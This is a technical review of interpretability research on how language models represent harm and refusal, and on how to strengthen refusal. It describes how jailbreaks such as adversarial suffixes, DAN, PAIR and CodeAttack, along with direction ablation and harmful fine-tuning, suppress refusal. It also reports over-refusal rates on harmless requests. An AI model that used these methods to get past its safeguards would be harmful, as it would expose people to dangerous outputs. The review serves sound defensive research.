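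If one basis direction points east and the other north, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes northeast but not southeast, which would require a negative amount of north. The cone excludes such combinations because moving backwards along a refusal direction weakens refusal.

To find a cone, the researchers repeatedly drew random directions from a trial cone, scored them against the three goals, and adjusted the basis to improve the scores. They also scored the basis directions, because these form the cone's edges and tend to fail first. They then tested each finished cone by ablating 256 directions drawn from it, one at a time.

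They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and describe all the directions in these cones as controlling refusal. But as they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled had only a weak effect on refusal. This happened faster in small Qwen2.5 models than in large ones, possibly because larger models have longer activations and so more room for separate directions. The 14-billion-parameter version has 5,120 numbers in each activation, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. The figure of five depends partly on how weak a direction's effect can be and still count.

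A cone could also exist in a model that uses only one direction. Suppose refusal depends on how far the activation extends to the northeast. Removing either the north or the east part of a purely northeast signal halves its projection on northeast. If half is too little to trigger refusal, both north and east will appear to control refusal, even though the model responds only to northeast.

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that different directions in the cone overcome refusals of different requests. The researchers sampled several directions from the model's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. This overcame more refusals than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, because chance variation in the answers then mattered more.

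### Directions at right angles can still affect each other

Two directions $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal when $r^\top v = 0$. Removing $v$ from an activation then leaves its projection on $r$ unchanged, but later layers take the altered activation as input and may add less of $r$ than they normally would. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this when they searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the one from difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

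They therefore propose a stricter requirement, which they call representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the normal activation at layer $l$, and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ the activation at that layer when researchers ablate $v$ throughout the model. Then $r$ and $v$ are independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v\big)$$

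The cosine measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The definition therefore requires that removing one direction leaves the other equally prominent throughout the network. In practice, the researchers penalized any change in the cosines at the last token of harmful requests during the search, rather than requiring exact equality.

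Even with this penalty, they found several directions in each model that disabled refusal more often than a random one. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found before it, and the later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate. Ablating four raised it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, and adding more brought smaller gains. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement, so those directions are probably versions of the same signal.

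Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This conclusion may be too strong because they optimised every direction to disable refusal. Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness showed that optimised edits can succeed in many places in a model, whether or not the original model relies on those places. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing whether text alone could affect one of the independent directions. They generated adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a request, that weakened this direction. The suffixes produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Some inputs can therefore act on the direction, although the researchers designed these inputs to do so.

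The search may also have missed mechanisms, because the researchers trained all the directions towards the same sample replies, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. Other studies find further divisions by comparing different kinds of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into two components, one that takes effect from layer 9 and another from around layer 20. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a direction derived from safety refusals left in place 30 to 50% of the refusals of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities.

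### Why several directions don't provide a backup

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested whether the extra directions work as backups by ablating only the difference-in-means direction in four models. On 200 harmful prompts, the attack success rate rose sharply in all four, so whatever other refusal signals these models had were not enough to maintain refusal. Coalson and Hong call such a system "fail-open", because a partial failure leads to a harmful answer, where a safer design would refuse.

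A simple threshold could explain why a direction can cause refusal on its own when added, yet can't sustain refusal when another direction is removed. Suppose a harmful request normally produces two signals of 3 points each, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 4. Removing either signal leaves 3 points, so the model answers. Adding 5 points of either signal to a harmless request makes the model refuse. For either signal to serve as a backup at its normal strength, the threshold would have to be below 3.

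Representational independence doesn't settle this, because it concerns only whether removing one signal changes another. The remaining signal may still be unable to trigger refusal on its own. In the threshold example, the model would need both signals even if they were perfectly independent.

The models can withstand the loss of some directions. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the independent direction they had tested with suffixes, the models gave harmful answers only about a third of the time. The serious weakness is the strongest direction, which is also the easiest to find, since finding it takes only two sets of requests and a subtraction. Coalson and Hong therefore tried to train models in which several directions could each maintain refusal alone.

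### How jailbreaks weaken the direction

Ablation requires access to a model's activations, but a jailbreak can reduce activation along the refusal direction through text alone. Arditi and colleagues studied this in Qwen 1.8B with one adversarial suffix, a type of text that usually looks meaningless to people. They ran 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured how closely the activation at the last token aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one.

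Arditi and colleagues traced part of the change to attention. On ordinary harmful requests, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended mainly to the request itself. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended more to the suffix and less to the request, and contributed much less to the refusal direction. They also carried less information from the harmful words to the point where the answer begins. This analysis covers one suffix and one small model, and the researchers do not offer it as a full explanation.

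Yu and colleagues examined more attacks, using 400 harmful requests and three models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They tested suffixes found by automated search, prompts refined by a genetic algorithm, rewrites by a second language model, and human-written templates. For the successful attacks, they compared each request's activations before and after the attack changed its wording. The average change pointed away from refusal in nearly every layer, far more clearly than in a baseline built from random groups of requests.

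Coalson and Hong found the same pattern with six attacks. They measured the cosine between the difference-in-means direction and the activations, averaged across layers. All six attacks lowered it substantially, by up to 83% compared with the plain harmful requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that the signal along this direction falls markedly under jailbreak prompts. These measurements alone don't show that the weaker signal caused the harmful answers, because a jailbreak also changes the length, style and apparent topic of a prompt.

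Yu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks succeed because they weaken the refusal signal. They took successful jailbreaks and restored the signal to its average level on the original harmful requests. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks, and they saw no loss in text quality. They conclude that many kinds of attack work by ablating the refusal direction.

The restoration test is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even to discuss yoga. Restoring it might therefore also stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. The ablation results strengthen the argument by showing that losing this signal is enough to produce harmful answers. Even so, an attack that weakens the signal may leave part of it in place and may change other things that matter.

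*HARC* (2026) challenges the idea of one shared mechanism by measuring harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. While the model was reading the prompt, DAN, a role-play attack, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, pushed the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack suppressed both signals.

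The finding about PAIR appears to conflict with Yu and colleagues and with Coalson and Hong, who included PAIR among the attacks that weaken the refusal direction. Different definitions of that direction may explain the disagreement. Both teams used difference in means, which can mix the recognition of harm with the push to refuse. Lower activation along that direction could therefore mean that the model no longer recognises the harm, is less inclined to refuse, or both.

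## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations at two token positions to distinguish weaker recognition of harm from a weaker tendency to refuse. Researchers usually extract the refusal direction from the post-instruction tokens, which are the template tokens that follow the request. Zhao's team also examined the last token of the request. The model can draw on the whole request at both positions, so they differ only in whether it has also processed the template tokens.

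### What changes between the request and the answer

Zhao and colleagues first gave three models the same harmful requests with and without the post-instruction tokens. Removing the tokens lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The researchers suggest that a model may not form its refusal signal until it processes these tokens. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. The models still refused most of the requests without the tokens, so refusal can't depend on them alone.

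A model that works properly refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so activations that group by harm will also group by refusal. To find out which information each position carries, the researchers therefore collected mistakes, meaning harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. For instance, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy.

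At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the activation $h$ of each mistake by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score places the mistake with the refused harmful requests. On average, the mistakes changed sides between the two positions.

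| Type of mistake | Grouping at the last token of the request | Grouping at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | With refused harmful requests | With answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refused | With answered harmless requests | With refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and just before the answer they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. This held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. When a model refused a harmless request about trading, its activations at the end of the request still looked like those of other harmless requests. Individual requests varied around the averages, and only some of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered kept a positive harmfulness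 score.

### Testing the harmfulness direction with an inverted question

To test whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions from the models' activations by difference in means. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for answered ones, at the last post-instruction token. The two directions were almost at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse nearly all of them, so adding the directions and measuring refusal can't show whether they represent different things.

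The researchers separated recognising harm from refusing with a reply inversion task. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reversed the usual pattern, in which a model responds affirmatively to harmless requests and negatively to harmful ones.

The models normally answered "No" on harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

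This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the activations and the two directions had opposite effects. If the harmfulness direction only made refusal wording more likely, it would have strengthened "No". If it only made affirmative words more likely, it could not have caused refusals of ordinary requests. A change in the model's judgement of harm explains both results. The effects were similar with other wordings of the question.

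The task reveals less about the refusal direction. Adding the direction can't have much visible effect when the model already answers "No", nor can subtracting it when the model already answers "Certainly". Subtracting it on harmless requests was more informative, and tended to produce affirmative answers. The direction may therefore carry a general preference for negative replies over affirmative ones, which is close to the researchers' view that it represents surface-level refusal.

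Qwen2 also seems to distinguish between kinds of harm at the end of the request and then produce much the same refusal signal for all of them. When directions were computed separately for each category of harm, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. The equivalent average for the refusal direction was 0.89.

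Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction. They suggest that a model uses its harm signal to decide whether to refuse, but that this signal alone may not always be enough to cause a refusal.

### Whether recognition leads to refusal depends on the model

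Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, looked for the same division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They switched off the attention heads that mattered most for refusal and compared activations with these heads on and off. Let $d_{\text{on}}$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests with the heads working, and $d_{\text{off}}$ the same difference with them disabled. The two axes are then roughly

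$$v_{\text{recognition}} \approx d_{\text{off}}, \qquad v_{\text{execution}} \approx d_{\text{on}} - d_{\text{off}}$$

The recognition axis captures what still distinguishes harmful requests when the refusal heads are off, and the execution axis captures what those heads add.

The cosine between the axes was about −0.9 in early layers and close to that of random pairs of directions in later ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an early reflex that ties recognition to refusal, followed by a separation. A simpler possible explanation for the early result is that the calculation itself can produce a strongly negative cosine, because $d_{\text{off}}$ appears with a plus sign in one axis and a minus sign in the other. The later separation has independent support from *HARC*, by Shei Pern Chua and colleagues. They computed the two directions by difference in means and found that, in the same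 Llama model, the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in the late layers.

Wu and colleagues then added the recognition axis while the models responded to 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to silence someone. Normally the models suggested, for example, politely asking the person to lower their voice. With the axis added, Llama interpreted 42% of the prompts as malicious, Mistral 74% and Qwen 96%. Mistral and Qwen refused about 93% of the prompts they interpreted this way, while Llama refused under 10% and usually wrote a dark answer with a warning.

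The researchers regard Llama's behaviour as a clear case of recognising harm without refusing. But half of the prompts asked for a story or description, and a model shouldn't necessarily refuse to write a gloomy story. Mistral and Qwen usually did refuse when they recognised harm.

In another test, they disabled the refusal heads and added the recognition axis at up to 20 times its normal scale. The models wrote more explicit text and never refused. This shows that a stronger harm signal can't produce refusal without those heads. In an intact model, though, the harm signal may trigger refusal through those heads, so the test doesn't show that recognition and refusal are independent there.

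The effect of the execution axis also varied by model. Adding it to everyday requests from one public dataset made Llama refuse 96% of them, Mistral 42% and Qwen 18%. These studies provide fairly good evidence that the two signals are separable, but how strongly they are linked seems to differ between model families.

### Different jailbreaks weaken different signals

If recognition and refusal are separate, a jailbreak can interfere with either. Chua and colleagues tested this with DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. Using only jailbreak prompts that had succeeded, they measured the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the last post-instruction token. They measured both signals again while the model wrote its answer. The table gives the results for a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

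| Attack | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Both signals while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (DAN) | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Below zero | Active | Strong |
| Code obfuscation (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

The result for PAIR conflicts with both the earlier studies of the refusal direction and *HARC*'s own statement that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt. *HARC*'s more careful wording, that jailbreaks suppress either signal or both, fits the data better but does not explain why the model answers when the refusal signal is active. That signal may be too weak to cause refusal, or the direction may not measure the same thing on rewritten prompts as on plain ones.

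Zhao and colleagues also found that jailbreaks work in more than one way. Adversarial suffixes and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion prompts sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative. They point out that jailbreaks and harmless requests may have similar representations at the last post-instruction token because the model is about to answer both. Similarity at that token is therefore poor evidence that a jailbreak has made the model represent a request as harmless.

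The three-way division is less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. DAN and PAIR each produced moderate to high levels of both signals, so the same attack can have different internal effects in different models. CodeAttack, however, looked much like harmless requests in both models, which makes it a difficult case for any defence that relies on the model recognising harm in the prompt.

### Recognition can return while the model is answering

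Chua and colleagues followed the two signals into the answer by averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They ablated the refusal direction to get harmful replies to requests that the model would otherwise refuse. They then computed a harmfulness direction for the answer, as the average for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones, and a refusal direction, as the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies.

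With the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks, the harm and refusal signals were both strong while the model answered, and close to their levels in other harmful replies. PAIR had pushed the harm signal below zero while the model was reading the prompt, so the model apparently recognised the harm once it started writing. The researchers believe the refusal signal came too late to change the course of the answer.

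Recognising harm is easier at this stage in one respect, because the model is processing its own harmful text rather than a disguised request. The comparison may also pick up a difference in topic between harmful and harmless replies. Chua and colleagues did not add or remove the answer directions to see whether behaviour changed, so their measurements show only that the information is present. Their defence is a more practical test of whether a model can learn to act on that information.

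### Training both signals to respond to harm

The defence, also called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), trains a model so that a harmful request activates both signals. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last token of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the last post-instruction token. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are

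$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$$

This is a hinge loss, so each penalty falls to zero once its value passes a set point. Chua and colleagues set the margin $m$ to 0.5. Suppose a harmful request gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$, so the model recognises the harm but isn't inclined to refuse. The loss is $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$, mostly from the missing refusal signal. A harmless request with the same values would have a loss of 0.4, all from the false recognition of harm.

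The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the answer directions. The model can then learn to respond to harm that an attack hides in the prompt but that becomes visible in the model's own text. Training also includes examples of written refusals and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless conversations. The method adjusts a small set of added weights, about 1% of the size of the original model, and recalculates the directions every 200 steps because training gradually shifts them.

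The word "coupling" is slightly misleading, because the loss adds two separate penalties and has no term comparing the two signals. A model could lower the loss by strengthening both signals without making refusal depend on recognition. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that coupling arises indirectly during training, but they found that the two directions became much more similar in the trained layers and later ones.

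They tested the defence against PAIR, CodeAttack, a persuasion attack and DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes. They measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and CoCoNot. Each cell gives the results before and after training.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over four attacks | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
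| CodeAttack alone | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.4% → 3.5% |
| Over-refusal on CoCoNot | 7.4% → 8.1% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

The average fell 4.67-fold for the smaller Llama model and 4.75-fold for the smaller Qwen model. Chua and colleagues call these averages attack success rates, but their appendix defines them as harmfulness scores. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. The baseline of 0.655 for the persuasion attack on Llama fits this definition and couldn't be a share of successful attacks, because 100 prompts can't produce 65.5 successes. A fall from 0.430 to 0.092 therefore means that replies became much less harmful on average, not that the share of harmful answers fell from 43% to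 9%.

Over-refusal mostly fell in the smaller models but rose in both larger ones, more than fivefold for Qwen 2.5 72B on CoCoNot. These increases weaken the paper's claim that the method doesn't increase over-refusal. The results still compare well with simpler training. Fine-tuning the small Llama model on the same data with an ordinary loss cut the average attack score to 0.157 but raised over-refusal on XSTest to 23.9%.

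Much of the improvement comes from parts of the method other than the two hinge losses. On the three attacks used to compare versions, the small Llama model had a harm score of 0.492 before training. Without any hinge loss, written refusals and the penalty for changing harmless replies lowered this to 0.233, and the full method lowered it to 0.120. For Qwen, the scores were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173. The hinge losses therefore roughly halved the remaining harm score in both models.

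The case for training at both positions is weaker. Training on the prompt alone gave Llama the same average attack score as the full method, and gave Qwen a slightly better one. Chua and colleagues justify the combination mainly by its lower over-refusal. In Qwen, over-refusal on XSTest was 2.6% with both positions and 5.7% with the prompt alone. In Llama, the figures were 3.5% and 3.9%, a difference of about one prompt.

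CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to stop in all four models. The researchers argue that its activations are nearly at right angles to both directions, so the loss provides almost no training signal. But the slope of a cosine is steepest at right angles, so this can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that training on plain harmful requests didn't generalise to code. Their proposed remedy, including disguised requests of this kind when computing the directions, would help in either case.

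Chua and colleagues designed HARC to resist attacks made through prompts. Someone with access to the weights could undo it by fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples. The team also did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works and write prompts to avoid both signals, so its robustness to such attacks is unknown.

### Which step fails in languages with little training data

Models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in another language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) machine-translated 385 harmful requests into other languages and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the requests in the languages with the most training data and over 70% in those with much less. These figures exclude incoherent replies but count every other reply that a classifier did not label a refusal, even if it would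 not have helped an attacker.

Researchers disagree about whether safety failures outside English come from recognition or refusal. According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), the refusal direction works across languages, but models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. This puts the failure in recognition. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on tests in 23 languages. Probes could still detect harm in languages where the models often failed to refuse. The probes' AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one) exceeded 0.85 in most of the languages, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

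Both accounts can be partly right, because a signal can be easy to detect and still be weak. Suppose harmful requests score 10 in English and 3 in Swahili, harmless ones score 0 in both, and the model refuses above 5. A probe would separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in either language, but the model would refuse the harmful ones only in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* does report smaller harm scores in languages with less training data. Whether recognition is too weak or the threshold for refusal is too high is then partly a matter of definition.

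Ifebi and colleagues found this pattern in languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi. Probes detected harm well, but the signal along the English refusal direction was often too weak to trigger refusal. In some of the languages with the least data, including Yoruba and Zulu, probe accuracy was close to chance in late layers, which suggests that recognition itself had failed. But Ifebi and colleagues read these activations at the last post-instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them. Probes at the end of the request might have detected more of the harm. Poor translation could also have removed some of the harm before the model read the text.

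In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied a larger model, Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages. They examined it in English and five of the Indian languages. In the middle layers, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with the harmfulness directions for the other languages. The direction that distinguished refusals from compliant answers was almost at right angles to the English harmfulness direction.

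Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap in refusals between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but weak recognition may well be part of the cause. The harm signal was considerably stronger in English, where the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages. Strengthening the signal also restored many refusals. When they took harmful requests that the model had answered in the Indian languages and added the harmfulness direction at each step of the reply, the model refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size.

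Another difference appears near the output of Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of the many specialised MLPs, or experts, in a layer. At a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. At the last layer, at most two were. The model may therefore detect harm in a similar way across languages but use different experts in each language to turn that detection into a refusal, and some of these experts may do so less reliably.

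An intervention that did not target recognition also helped. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of attention in the last layer, which normally worked against refusal, Sarvam-30B refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. It also refused one of 35 harmless requests and became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also complied with more harmful requests in the Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%). Its components for and against refusal were arranged similarly, but changing their strength was less effective, so the repair that worked in Sarvam-30B may not work in other models.

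## The features that make up a refusal

Difference in means reduces many requests to one direction, which hides how those requests differ. Suppose each request about weapons adds 2 units of a "weapons" signal and 3 units of a "refuse" signal to the activation, while each request about fraud adds 2 units of "fraud" and 3 of "refuse". With equal numbers of both, the average is 1 unit of "weapons", 1 of "fraud" and 3 of "refuse". No single request produces this mix, and the average alone doesn't show that it combines three signals. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover the separate signals.

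### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $f_i(x)$, one for each feature. Each feature also has a fixed vector $d_i$ in activation space. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding these vectors in the amounts that the encoder gives:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

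Here $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda\, S\big(f(x)\big)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features that mean nothing individually. This penalty makes "weapons" plus "refuse" the lowest-loss accurate description of a weapons request. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes each activation with 50 of its 32,768 features.

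Developers train SAEs on general text with no labels for harm or refusal. A language model then usually names each feature after reading the passages that activate it most. These names are guesses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, one feature was named for malware and doxxing requests with one set of prompts, and for transcribing attached media with another. Intervention gives better evidence. To ablate a set of features $A$, researchers subtract their contribution and leave everything else alone, including the reconstruction error:

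$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

### Features for harm drive features for refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they looked for features that pointed in nearly the same direction as refusal and ranked as important for the first token of the reply under attribution patching. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Suppressing these shared features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the category-specific ones, even on requests from the category those features were specific to. They therefore call the shared features refusal features and the others harm features.

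They then suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the post-instruction tokens. The activation of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed a much larger random set of features. The probability of "I" as the first token also fell sharply. This fits the order that Zhao and colleagues found using directions, in which recognition comes before refusal.

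The features' labels are less certain than their effect. Yeo and colleagues chose both groups from features that already resembled the refusal direction, so some of their "harm" features could be refusal features that respond to only one topic. The control used random features, which lack that resemblance, so it can't rule this out.

To study jailbreaks, the researchers took disguised harmful requests from a public dataset and had a language model rewrite each one to make the harm plain. They kept the roughly 40% of cases in which the model refused the plain version. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised version.

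| | Refusal features, Gemma | Refusal features, Llama | Harm features, Gemma | Harm features, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 40% | 49% | 10% |
| Jailbreak failed | 18% | 10% | 30% | 5% |

Successful jailbreaks weakened the refusal features in both Llama and Gemma. They also weakened the harm signal in Gemma, but left most of it in place in Llama. Adding phrases that present a request as fiction or satire also weakened the refusal features, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, the word "fictional" caused most of the drop, and also suppressing the harm features made little further difference. The word may therefore act on the same pathway as the harm features, though this is a single example.

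### Eleven kinds of refusal and one trade-off

Models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, or that call for abilities they don't have. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Faaiz Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had an average cosine similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

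The researchers then added each direction to the activations at several strengths. Each cell below gives the percentage of requests that Gemma refused, first for requests it should refuse and then for requests it should answer.

| Direction computed from | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 |
| Help with crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
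| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

Some directions need less strength than others to take effect, but they give nearly the same trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusal. The crime direction at medium strength and the person direction at high strength both produce 66% over-refusal, with 98% and 100% correct refusals respectively. Between weak and strong steering, these four directions gained at most 5 points of correct refusals and added 27 to 78 points of over-refusal. The unmodified model's refusal rates are uncertain. The researchers built the test so that it would refuse half of each group, yet weak steering towards refusal gives much less over-refusal than that.

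Overlap between the directions could explain the common path. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units along the other, so a strong push along either will activate whatever they share. Part of the overlap may come from the method, because 10 of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting an average drawn from the same pool of harmless requests.

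The choice of direction changed how the models refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model replied under the person direction that an AI is not capable of stealing, and under the incomplete-request direction that the question made no sense. The effect was clearest in Gemma, where every refusal under the person direction cited the model's limitations. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the same direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

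Removing directions gave a less clear result. On the same set of harmful prompts, ablating the direction for a single kind of refusal overcame 0 to 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds overcame 81%. Joad and colleagues see this as a sign of a shared core. But the mixed direction was also computed with a different set of harmless requests, which may explain some of the gap. Ablating Gemma's general harm direction overcame only 2% of refusals, which is also hard to reconcile with their statement that removing this direction makes safety refusals collapse.

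SAE features allow a more direct search for the core. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active just before the reply on refused requests than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, and a few hundred others appeared in only some. The widely shared features included ones for illicit content and disinformation, while the rest included features tied to legal disclaimers or to short replies such as "I don't understand".

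This core may be smaller than it appears. An SAE typically activates only dozens of features at one token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that rarely activate, and these same features could fill the end of every list. Better evidence for a shared core comes from a test in which the researchers steered with the average vector of just ten top features for each kind, which again raised refusal and over-refusal together.

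A feature can belong to a refusal direction without doing much to cause refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* splits a small model's direction for declining to answer questions into several stylistic features. Only one of them produces the opening word of the refusal, and that feature accounts for the direction's causal effect.

### Features that become active when others are removed

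In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Nirmalendu Prakash and colleagues searched for sets of features whose removal would end a refusal. They used 861 harmful prompts and the same two models as Yeo's team, which included several of the same people. For each prompt, they started with features close to the refusal direction, then discarded those that had little effect on the probability of "I". Removing the remaining features led to harmful answers on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of random active features did so on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

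Across all prompts, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. The team searched far fewer candidates in Llama, whose output became incoherent when they removed more, so these counts don't show that refusal is more widely distributed in Gemma.

Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts. Under the ablation formula, removing an inactive feature subtracts nothing, so the team expected that leaving these features out of the sets would make no difference. When they left them out, the number of prompts with harmful answers fell to 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma, or 43% and 12% of the total. Removing the active features probably switches on some of the inactive ones, which then help restore the refusal. This resembles the compensation between attention layers described earlier.

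In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on template tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the first token, a marker that opens every text. Tokens in these models can only draw on earlier tokens, so the first token's activation is the same whatever the user asks. A feature that becomes active there therefore can't be a second detector of harm. It could still influence refusal, because later tokens can draw on the first one. But the effect might also come from disturbing that token, which Yeo and colleagues excluded from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large.

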